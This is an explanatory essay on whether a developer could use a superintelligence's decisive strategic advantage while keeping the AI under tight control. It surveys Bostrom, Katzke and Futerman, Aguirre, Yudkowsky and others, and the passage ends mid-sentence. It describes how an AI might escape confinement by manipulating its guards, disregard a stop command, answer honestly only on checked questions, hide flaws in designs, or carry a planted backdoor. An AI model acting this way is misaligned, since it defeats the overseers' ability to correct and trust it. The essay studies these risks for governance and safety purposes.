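# Whether a developer can use a decisive AI advantage without giving the AI the freedom to seize it

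## What a decisive advantage is and what it means to control the AI behind it

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. The first developer to do so, whether a company, a state project or a coalition, might gain a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. Writers on AI strategy call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

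A developer would need its AI's help to use that lead. It would also have reason to be wary of the AI, because no one has a reliable way to ensure that a very capable system has the goals its makers intended. People lose control of an AI when it acts against their intentions and they can no longer correct, constrain or stop it. An AI able to overpower a rival state might well be able to overpower its developer. So the developer has to give the AI enough freedom to win but not enough to take over, and whether this is possible is an open question.

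### Having the advantage, using it, holding it

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead in technology and other assets that its position was "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This standard is demanding, and what meets it changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination also takes much more than the power to destroy. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate the world without being able to run it, and according to the entry, a dominant party may also have to be safe from every later attack.

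Bostrom uses made-up figures to show how a modest lead could become decisive. Suppose an AI takes a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, and that after nine months it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside the project does. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before the next project reaches the nine-month point. The gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union were very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, four for the intercontinental missile and one for putting a person into space. Gaps of that size between AI projects would be decisive if AI improves very fast at the end, but probably not otherwise.

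Having such an advantage doesn't mean using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The United States instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. Some readers doubt that the advantage existed. One participant in the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity and much of its army in 1941–42, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities.

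People also hold back for reasons that have little to do with strength. States rarely risk everything, and leaders can't foresee what will follow an irreversible act. Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of the sixty may go on to dispossess the other twenty-five. Conquest by nuclear war would also have done almost unthinkable harm. Bostrom expects several of these restraints to be weaker or absent in an AI that acts as a single agent. He also expects that anyone far enough ahead could take over with less harm, and that a state able to disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted to do it.

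Who holds the advantage is a separate question. Grace remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, any small group inside the country would have found it hard to do the same. The scientists who built the bomb worked under the army, and the army under an elected government. An ASI complicates this chain because, unlike a bomb, it may have goals of its own. Bostrom grants that whoever controls the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage, but adds that "the more immediate locus of the power is in the system itself", which might assert itself against its own project as well as against the rest of the world. The developer could therefore formally own the advantage while the AI actually held it.

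### The argument in four steps

That worry can be made into an argument:

1. A superior AI is not yet power. An ASI on an isolated computer has changed nothing outside the room.
2. Turning it into power takes four permissions. The developer must deploy the AI widely, let it act without approval, give it resources, and rely on output that people cannot check.
3. An AI that has those permissions, and goals different from the developer's, could use the same advantage against the developer.
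4. So the developer cannot have the advantage without exposing itself to the AI.

Katzke and Futerman make a related case in a paper on the race to superintelligence.

The opening claim is mostly conceptual, distinguishing an ability from its exercise. Historical cases suggest that the gap between them can be wide in practice. Participants in Grace's reading group argued over Cortés and Pizarro, each of whom conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Sceptics replied that disease contributed and that local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing everyone else's. In both examples, superior means were not enough to rule without allies or protection.

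Step 2 is an empirical claim and the step most open to dispute. Which permissions a developer needs depends on what it already has and whom it wants to beat. A great power has its own army, factories and money, and may need little from its AI except plans and designs. Bostrom himself writes that an AI that only answers questions could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the developer can do without at least some of the four permissions.

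But he also writes that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and that a single pliable human accomplice would probably be enough for it to prepare a takeover. On that view, an AI needs no permissions, and withholding them protects nobody for long. This assumes a system with extreme skill at persuasion or hacking, though. With weaker systems, it matters whether the program can spend money, and most of the interesting cases involve weaker systems.

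Step 3 is mainly conceptual, because skill at outplanning an adversary doesn't depend on who the adversary is. How much that skill achieves against a particular adversary is an empirical question. Unlike the rival, the developer has the computers the AI runs on, can read its logs and can shut it down. But an AI can do terrible harm while falling far short of domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala proposed the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to threaten a catastrophe, which he defined as serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. He also argued that where several AI projects exist, an AI might move early despite poor odds if waiting would let another AI move first and leave it with even worse odds.

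The conclusion follows only if we add a premise that the four steps leave unstated, that the permissions a developer must grant the AI to beat a rival are also enough for the AI to beat the developer. If the developer can win by granting less than the AI would need, a careful developer could use its advantage without giving the AI the freedom to seize it. How much less it can grant depends on the rival and the lead. A few well-chosen designs from the AI might be enough to defeat a rival that is two years behind and has a weak military. To defeat a nuclear power that is a few months behind, the developer may have to grant the AI broad permissions.

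### Tight control and the four permissions

Tight control means that people approve each consequential action, that the AI holds no resources of its own, and that people can stop it at any time. A developer may loosen this control by granting any of the four permissions, each of which some ordinary software already has.

Wide deployment means running the AI in many places at once, as calculators run on nearly every phone. An AI acts without approval when it does what a spam filter does in moving a message out of the inbox without checking with the user. Resources are money, computers, machines or staff that the AI can use. Trading programs can use their firms' money, and Sotala notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. A driver who follows a satnav in an unfamiliar city relies on output she cannot check, because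 she cannot tell whether a route it rejected was faster.

These examples also show that the permissions come apart:

| Everyday system | Widely deployed | Acts without approval | Has resources | People take its output on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Yes | No | No | No, anyone can redo the sum |
| Satnav | Yes | No, the driver steers | No | Yes |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No | No, the junk folder is open |
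| Trading program at one firm | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, the accounts show the result later |

Tight control is a real option because the permissions are separable, so a developer can grant one and withhold the rest. But the definition of tight control rules out only some of them. It forbids giving the AI resources or letting it act without approval. It allows wide deployment if there are enough people to approve the AI's actions, and it allows reliance on output that nobody can check, since a person can approve every action without understanding any of them.

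In *Superintelligence 15*, her notes on a later chapter, Grace weighed the burden of requiring human approval against its benefits. An AI that checks in once a day and does an enormous number of tasks in between takes little of its overseers' time. If a person had to understand every internal decision the AI made, it would be very slow, perhaps too slow to compete with rivals without such oversight. She also asked how a person would spot a subtle flaw in a plan for something as large as the future. The AI would have to summarise the plan and direct the person's attention to the detail that mattered. That works when the AI knows which features might bother people but isn't sure whether they would. It fails when the AI is wrong about human values and doesn't know how, and it would fail more badly if the AI wanted the flaw to go unnoticed.

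The power to stop the AI has a similar weakness. Bostrom points out that a stop command helps with harmless failures, where the AI has misunderstood and will accept correction. But if carrying out the earlier order has become a final goal for the AI, it will disregard the command to stop. An off switch that the developer controls is better than a command, as long as the AI runs only on computers the switch can shut down. Of the permissions a developer might give the AI, wide deployment makes this hardest to guarantee.

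### Oracle, genie, sovereign, tool

Bostrom sorts possible superintelligences into four types, which he calls castes and which can be roughly ranked by how much freedom they have. An oracle only answers questions. Its owner can box it completely, meaning confine it so that it affects the world only through one approved channel. The only permission it strictly needs is for people to rely on answers they cannot check, and it does not need even that when an answer is easy to verify, as a mathematical proof is.

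A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes these commands as limited in scope, so that they can be completed with a bounded amount of effort and resources. It notes that such an AI could ask its user questions before and during the task. A genie acts in the world, so it needs some resources, and it may take many steps without approval for each one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range aims. At full scale it has all four permissions, although Grace observes that the label would also fit an AI that worked in an office and had no ambition to take over the world.

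Tools don't fall on this scale, because they are defined by the absence of goal-directed behaviour, and a tool could be supervised closely or not at all. Grace imagines a program that reads scientific papers and writes popular books all day, unsupervised, without aiming at anything in particular. Bostrom suspects that the safety of a very capable tool would be an illusion. To replace an agent, it would need a powerful general search for solutions, and such a search may find a plan that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody wanted, or may begin to manage its own work by acquiring computers and removing interruptions. A commenter under *Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's session on tools, found this hard to reconcile with present software, since a general-purpose constraint solver also searches hard and its user can be fairly sure that no agent will appear during the run. That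 is good evidence about constraint solvers, but weaker evidence about systems with a rich model of the world and of the people in it.

Bostrom thinks that oracles, genies and sovereigns ultimately unlock the same power. A genie that is only asked questions acts as an oracle, and an oracle could write step-by-step instructions for what a genie would have done, or even a genie's source code. The types differ in which safety precautions a developer can apply, and on those grounds alone he would rank the oracle above the genie and the genie above the sovereign. He thinks the gain in safety easily outweighs the small losses of speed and convenience. This is a problem for step 2 of the argument, because if an oracle unlocks as much as a sovereign, a developer can have the advantage and keep the AI in its box. But the losses may not stay small if a rival is close behind, and an army that carries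 out an oracle's instructions without understanding them loses much of the safety the box was meant to provide.

### How an AI comes to act on its own

A developer that intends to keep tight control of its AI may still fail to. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala collects the ways this could happen and argues that blocking one leaves the others open.

An AI may escape by manipulating the people who guard it or by exploiting a technical weakness in its confinement. Escape needs no one's permission, so it depends on the AI's abilities and the developer's security, and hardly at all on the developer's strategy.

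Sotala expects that people may also release an AI on purpose. A firm that lets an AI run its business may outcompete firms that don't, and established companies that hesitate leave an opening for start-ups with less to lose. Someone may come to think that confining the AI is wrong, or to see it as something like a child. Others may be confident, perhaps mistakenly, that the AI is harmless because it is too weak to do damage or because they have given it good values. A side that is losing a war might free a dangerous AI because it prefers a small chance of rescue to near-certain death. In a later summary, Sotala added criminals and terrorists, who may want the AI to do damage.

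Competition and desperation matter most for a decisive advantage, because a developer in a close race feels competitive pressure and a rival that falls behind may become desperate. A developer that releases its AI to win has knowingly taken step 2 of the argument. If its rival then releases its own AI out of desperation, the developer's own restraint no longer determines whether anyone loses control.

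In the last route on the list, the AI is confined in name only. People remain formally in charge but no longer have the time, knowledge or confidence to overrule it. The developer has granted only one permission, reliance on the AI's advice, and the AI has in effect acquired the others through the people who act on that advice. Sotala gives the example of a military robot that locates snipers and points them out to soldiers. Once the soldiers trust it, he suggests, they are more or less carrying out its orders, and fitting it with a gun would only remove a formality.

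This matters only while the AI's goals are uncertain, because a developer that knew its AI was fully trustworthy could grant it all four permissions without becoming less safe.

For any other developer, whether the argument applies to a given arrangement depends on what people must let the AI do, what they can still check or stop, and whether the advantage left under those limits would be enough to dominate a capable rival. The same tests apply to a proposal, a system in use and a military rulebook.

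## The argument that a race to superintelligence hands power to the system

Many people who want their country to build superintelligence first have a defensive reason. They expect that somebody will build it soon and that whoever is first will be able to overpower everyone else, so they want a democracy to be first. Their critics accept most of this but think that winning the race would mean handing power to the AI.

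### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", and complete dominance over states that lack it (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Later that year Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He wrote of an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the years after the Soviet Union fell, when the United States had no equal.

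A country can want to do well in AI without racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines a country as racing when its main aim in advanced AI is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, before anyone else. A racing country has reason to avoid rules that slow its own work and to hold back its competitors. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians still wanted only a general technological lead.

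*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) calls the racers' view the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI to take over most AI research, after which even a small lead would widen by itself. They also expect AI to make possible missile defences that render nuclear retaliation futile, cyberattacks that disable it, huge coordinated drone swarms, and factories that can expand production enormously. They think the leader could at some point disarm everyone else with little loss to itself. Some hope that a coalition of democracies could use its lead to press other states into a non-proliferation agreement without ever having to strike.

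All of this assumes that the operators can keep the system under control. Amadori works for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so he isn't neutral in this debate. Still, supporters of racing would probably accept how he and his colleagues describe the disagreement. Both camps think that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would outmanoeuvre any human attempt to control it. They disagree about whether someone will find a reliable method of control in time. The case for racing therefore depends on a forecast that researchers will find one in time, and racing gives them less time to do it.

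### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, accept the assumptions of those racing to build superintelligence and ask what else must be true if those assumptions hold. They don't try to settle how near superintelligence is or how hard it would be to control.

Their "decisive military advantage" is narrower than Bostrom's term, since it concerns only the ability to beat other states' armed forces. They argue that a superintelligence can provide one only if military capability advances extremely fast. An advantage is relative, so if the gains come gradually, other states will build their own systems and keep rough parity. A slow project whose result is obvious in advance also gives rivals time to sabotage or bomb it. The AI must also be able to break nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China,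 but it won't risk losing a major city to do so, and a rival that can still credibly threaten such a loss remains safe from domination.

These conditions make losing control of the system both more serious and more likely. It is more serious because an AI able to overwhelm the armed forces of every great power could also overwhelm those of the state that built it. It is more likely because the AI must outclass today's armies, every other advanced AI, and any plausible alliance of the two, which suggests that it improved very quickly near the end, perhaps by doing its own research. Safety methods that worked on one version may fail on a version many times more capable, and there would be very little time to invent new ones. A race also gives states a reason to move money and people from control research to capabilities.

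A footnote in the paper considers an obvious way to avoid this problem, in which a frontrunner pulls ahead slowly through years of modest gains. Katzke and Futerman think this path is less likely because the losing states would see the result coming in time to spy or attack, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. They rely on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which suggests that a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier.

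That footnote matters a great deal, because a leader that pulled away slowly would have years to test its methods of control. The footnote's reasons are plausible but not decisive. How far the gains spread depends partly on what the leader releases, and in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) themselves describe American export controls meant to deny rivals AI chips and models. A rival that sees defeat coming may also be unable to prevent it. They suggest that China might attempt a limited strike on American data centres, but that would risk nuclear war, and a cautious government might prefer to keep building AI and hope to avoid defeat.

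Even if both claims are granted, a state that cares only about its own survival might still race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman answer that each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, so an agreement that both sides can verify would lower the 20%. But the important number for whether a developer can keep its advantage is the 10% chance of losing control, and they take no position on how large that chance really is.

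Even a state that keeps control of the system could lose the power it won to some of its own people. The few who direct the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over a foreign army, so a coup would become much easier. Amadori and colleagues add that an engineer could plant a hidden back door in the system and take it over.

### Does the system have to act on its own?

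Katzke and Futerman write that, to provide a decisive military advantage, these systems "will likely be designed as goal-directed agents able to act autonomously". They give little argument for this, although their claim about severity depends on it. Suppose an AI designs a missile interceptor, and the army then builds and crews it. If the AI turned hostile, it would know a great deal and might have hidden a flaw in the design, but it wouldn't control the people and machines that could beat every other army. If the AI flies the interceptors itself, it can use them against its owner.

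Their 2025 article contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which need human operators. But states choose to keep a person in the launch decision, and could in principle leave it to a computer. The contrast is between two designs, and a developer could choose the more cautious one for its AI too. So this step in the argument needs a reason why a developer that chose caution would lose the advantage.

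Speed may be one reason to let an AI act without human approval. People cannot approve the interception of each missile in a large salvo, or each move in a cyberattack that takes milliseconds. That is a reason to automate, but not necessarily to use a general agent with goals, since a narrow program can fire an interceptor. Volume is a better reason. A state that wants to run a million drones, or a whole industry without workers, doesn't have enough officers and managers to supervise every action. A third reason is the rapid self-improvement that Katzke and Futerman describe, which slows to human speed if the AI has to wait for a person's approval before each experiment.

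In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a proposal for managing the race, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether a state can risk restraining its superintelligence when rivals have left theirs unrestrained.

On the other side, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that people can safely get at least some of the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents, and can give up some benefits for the sake of safety. The point at issue is whether the remaining benefits include a decisive advantage.

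The argument from rivalry is weakest where Katzke and Futerman's own assumption holds. A state whose AI already outclasses every other system has no equally fast opponent to keep up with, so it can make its AI wait without falling behind. The pressure to give the AI more freedom comes earlier, while the developer is trying to get ahead. It returns if the leader can't tell how far ahead it is, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could produce pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power. This makes a fairly good case that a developer needs autonomous AI to win a close race, and a weaker case that it needs autonomous AI afterwards.

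### Control Inversion

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey, includes an older prediction that the military might control a very intelligent machine, but that the machine would control whoever controlled it. Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) argues for this idea in detail. Aguirre is a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He writes that a tool gives power to its user, but that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and above all autonomous, it increasingly absorbs power instead. He argues that the first developer to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

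By control he means a good deal more than an off switch. People have "meaningful human control" when they can:

- understand what the system is doing
- change its goals
- set boundaries on its behaviour
- override its decisions
- shut it down in an emergency

Tight control covers the last two and most of the third, but a developer could have such control without understanding the AI or knowing how to change its goals.

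One of Aguirre's arguments is that control is adversarial, because it sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He thinks people would lose the contest, whatever constraints they started with. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one* (2025), raised the counterexample of a genie, which is immensely powerful and still obeys whoever owns the lamp. Aguirre asked him to imagine a version of Aguirre who ran a thousand times faster than everyone else, physically and mentally. He said neither Greenberg nor the US government could control that version of him if he didn't want to be controlled.

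That is right about the imaginary Aguirre, who has a fast body and can go where he likes. An AI in a data centre thinks fast but depends on electricity and machines that people control, at least until it can copy itself elsewhere. The reply also leaves out that the lamp guarantees the genie's obedience. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* (2025), a chapter of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre grants that a completely obedient AGI is conceivable but says nobody knows how to make one. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it is still an open research question whether anyone can make a system corrigible when it is capable enough to resist.

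Aguirre's more interesting argument applies even if the AI is perfectly willing to cooperate. Suppose someone asks it to invent a fusion reactor, and it needs to know whether the reactor should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If it thinks a thousand times faster than a person, the answer will seem to take ages, so it will probably make that decision itself, and many others like it. Aguirre compares the overseer to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her own company. Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff would find ways to make decisions without her, because the company can't stop every time she goes to bed. If she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, which is ten working weeks.

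### What a slow overseer can still do

Clark, who works at Anthropic, finds the analogy persuasive, but it leaves out that the AI, unlike a company, can be made to stop. A pause takes up a great deal of the AI's own time, but the developer loses only calendar time, and the rival's progress is also measured in calendar time. A developer with a six-month lead that halts its AI for one day in every ten loses about eighteen days of it.

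The overseers would have to check the AI's work within that day. In ten days, an AI running at fifty times human speed does 500 days of work. Even if checking took as long as the work itself, 500 reviewers could finish in a day, and a great power can find that many. With a thousand copies of the AI, it would need half a million reviewers, which it probably can't find. So the overseers fall behind only if the AI is both fast and widely deployed. Even then, they could keep up if checking is much quicker than doing the work, or if the developer uses other AIs to check, though it would then have to trust those AIs.

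According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), effective control doesn't require people to approve every action, since limited permissions, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can provide some of it. But an organisation that can switch the system off has little control if it cannot then keep its essential services running. This seems a fairer standard than either Aguirre's five properties or approval of every action. A developer would meet it only by staying able to fight and govern without the AI, which becomes harder as the AI does more of both.

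*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) offers a bolder reply, that an AI's speed gives its overseers leverage over it. Major experiments take months or years however clever the experimenter is, so competence grows in what the paper calls an explosion in slow motion. A fast AI also has less idle time to absorb the wait for authorisation, so each compulsory stop slows it proportionally more. Even an AI that can persuade people to help it must still get past physical keys or rules that require several people's consent. The paper concedes that this fails where everything is digital, as with automatic financial transfers or a cloud system that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure.

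Slow experiments help a developer keep control of a superintelligence, but they also make a sudden leap in military power less likely, and Katzke and Futerman showed that the developer's advantage depends on such a leap. If a superintelligence takes years to turn its ideas into weapons, both its owner and its owner's rivals are safer from it. Cyber operations are the exception, because an AI could use them quickly against the owner as well as the rivals.

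A page by the research group AI Impacts, *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through inferiority*, records a simpler objection, that people don't usually lose power by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many decisions for them. This is true, and it is evidence against the view that inferiority is enough by itself. It is a weaker objection to Aguirre, who is concerned about the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A chess program has only one of these to a high degree, and it has no goals outside the game.

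As an alternative to this combination, he proposes what he calls Tool AI, which may be very strong in one or two of the three respects but not in all of them. In the podcast he gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of the narrow but powerful systems he would like more of. *Control Inversion* also concedes that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory through formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification, if developers built them with extreme care and expanded their abilities gradually. He thinks this would require developers to reverse nearly all of their present priorities. The thesis is therefore narrower than the title suggests, and a developer with a long lead and a lot of patience might keep control of a superintelligence.

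His remaining argument is about why he doesn't expect anyone to be patient. Like Sotala, he expects competitors to hand over more and more decisions, until a military commander does little except click "yes, go ahead". This depends on institutions and on how close the rival is, not on the nature of superintelligence, so the argument is about races rather than control as such. It still applies to Aschenbrenner, because he recommended racing.

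Some people would say that this commander has lost nothing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control primarily as how effectively people can do the things they want, and only secondarily as commanding something else. Under that definition, a ruler whose AI reliably got him what he wanted would be in control, however little he understood. Aguirre compares the same arrangement to parents looking after their children's interests, where nobody thinks the children are in charge. A developer that wants to dominate a rival would have trouble telling whether it is in the ruler's position or the children's, because both look like success while its goals match the AI's. By the time those goals diverge, the developer may have no means left to object.

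People who work on the problem are less certain than either side's rhetoric suggests. Clark thinks Aguirre's arguments are becoming harder to rebut, since things he and others have warned about for years are now ordinary properties of deployed systems. A safety researcher who runs the non-profit Resolution told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2026) that AI companies' plans for keeping superintelligence under control could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a crucial change as models surpass human intelligence, which would make success with weaker models a poor guide.

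### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

Aschenbrenner, and later Katzke and Futerman, compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The comparison is useful because the bomb had no goals, so loss of control doesn't explain why the United States didn't dominate the world while it alone had the weapon. After Nagasaki, President Truman forbade the army to drop another bomb without his authority, and from 1947 a civilian commission held the stockpile.

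The stockpile was small. Declassified American government figures put it at two weapons in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Besides von Neumann, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's atomic plants before that country became a threat.

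In May 1949 a US military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously hinder its army's advance into western Europe. In 1950, a few months after the US atomic monopoly ended, the policy paper NSC 68 rejected preventive war for much the same reason, and because many Americans would find it repugnant.

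American officials also did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, with the help of designs its spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. If the United States had been waiting for a larger stockpile before using its lead, it would have waited too long.

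Katzke and Futerman hold that a decisive advantage must overcome nuclear deterrence. Their list of conditions looks too short, because the United States faced no nuclear deterrent between 1945 and 1949 and still didn't achieve domination. The Soviet army was enough to deter it. Even a state that could neutralise every nuclear missile would have to defeat large conventional forces and, if it wanted to rule, hold and govern the territory. The United States lacked the soldiers and officials for that. This history supports the critics of racing, because a superintelligence might supply substitutes in enormous numbers, but it would have to run them, which would give it wide deployment, resources and a great deal of freedom to act without approval.

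Groves had a more limited aim. Aguirre observes that whoever reaches AGI first hasn't won until it stops the others from continuing, and stopping them needn't involve governing anyone. In the late 1940s, that would have meant finding and destroying a handful of Soviet plants, but the Americans knew too little about where the plants were and how close the Soviets were to a bomb. An AI that worked this out from intelligence reports could have remained an adviser, with people flying the aircraft. The Americans would have had to trust its answer, and the strikes would have left the Soviet army intact.

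## An AI that only gives answers

The most cautious way to use a superintelligence would be as an oracle, the most restricted of Bostrom's four types. People would ask it questions and do everything else themselves. A government might ask its oracle how to shoot down missiles, then have its own engineers and soldiers carry out the plan. The AI would have no money, machines or authority. The government would grant at most one of the four permissions, reliance on output that people cannot check. This approach is safe only to the extent that the government can avoid relying on such output.

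### What an oracle would give its owner

Bostrom sees the appeal of oracles on safety grounds, but in *Superintelligence* he leaves open which of his types of AI would be safest overall. One reason is that an oracle would give its operator power, and he worries that the operator might have no legitimate claim to it and might not use it for the common good. He also thinks contact with an oracle could endanger the person asking the questions.

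He suggests several ways to use an oracle that nobody trusts. People can ask for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. If checking every answer would take too much work, they can check a random sample and, if the whole sample is right, infer that most of the other answers are too. Biologists do something similar with AlphaFold. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so nobody checks most of AlphaFold's predictions. Biologists trust them largely because the program did very well in a blind test in 2020, in which the organisers compared its predictions with shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published.

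Unlike AlphaFold, a superintelligence with its own goals might have a reason to do well on a test and badly afterwards. Bostrom concedes that checking a sample of an oracle's answers can't make it trustworthy on questions that people can't check at all, because a deceptive oracle could tell the truth only on the questions it expected them to check.

### Points 28 to 30 of *AGI Ruin*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, thinks that the answers worth having are all of the kind that people can't check. His essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Three of them are about checking:

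- Point 28: The AI is smarter than its overseers in whatever domain they use it for. They can't go through all the options it considered or foresee all the consequences of what it proposes.
- Point 29: An output passes through the real world, which is huge and only partly known, before it has its effects. People can't tell by inspecting the output whether those effects will be good.
- Point 30: If people can't already perform a pivotal act, one large deed that stops every other project from building a dangerous AI, then a plan for it must draw on something the AI has worked out and they haven't. Their own knowledge won't be enough to work out everything the plan will do.

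He concludes that no AI output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world after they check it. Elsewhere in the list he argues that nothing much weaker than a pivotal act would help. He adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plans in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. They couldn't be sure they fully understood the effects of a plan even if it came from a human of their own intelligence who was trying to fool them.

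A pivotal act falls short of world domination, but a developer that could stop every rival project would be well on the way to it. If Yudkowsky is right, an oracle's owner has to choose between answers it can check and answers that would be decisive.

### Finding and checking

The argument in point 30 is that if we could not have found a plan, we cannot work out what it will do. This does not hold in general. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them in an hour with pencil and paper.

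Yudkowsky would probably reply that a plan can't be checked the way a multiplication can. Later in the list he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody then knew. But that person could still build one and feel the air. Engineers often rely on tests of things they don't fully understand.

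Tests only cover the effects someone thinks to look for. Around 1930 chemists introduced a new family of gases, the CFCs, for use in refrigerators, because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Tests confirmed both properties. It took until 1974 for two chemists to work out that the same gases could destroy the ozone layer, even though nobody had hidden this flaw.

People can check an answer they could not have found if they can state in advance what would make it right and then look for that in the answer. Yudkowsky's argument holds when all the consequences of the answer matter. A counterexample would have to be a strategically powerful answer that people can check without working out its consequences.

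Codebreaking may come closest. Much of the world's encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring numbers more than 600 digits long, although governments have begun to replace it because quantum computers might one day factor them. The owner of an oracle that could factor such numbers could check each answer as easily as Cole's and use it to read a rival's messages. This would be an enormous advantage, but the Allies read much of Germany's coded traffic in the Second World War and still needed armies to win.

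Software is another candidate. In 2009 a team in Sydney finished a machine-checked proof that seL4, the small program at the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, the proof had about 200,000, and the work took roughly twenty person-years. An AI good at proofs could greatly reduce this work. A government could then have the AI rewrite its military software to be much harder to hack, without trusting the AI, because a simple program would check the proofs.

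But the proof covers only what the specification mentions. The seL4 proof left out how long operations take, and attackers can sometimes work out secrets from timing. Somebody has to write a specification that includes everything they care about, and no program can check whether it does.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which let outsiders try checking an AI's answers on a large scale. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. These covered about 42% of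 the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

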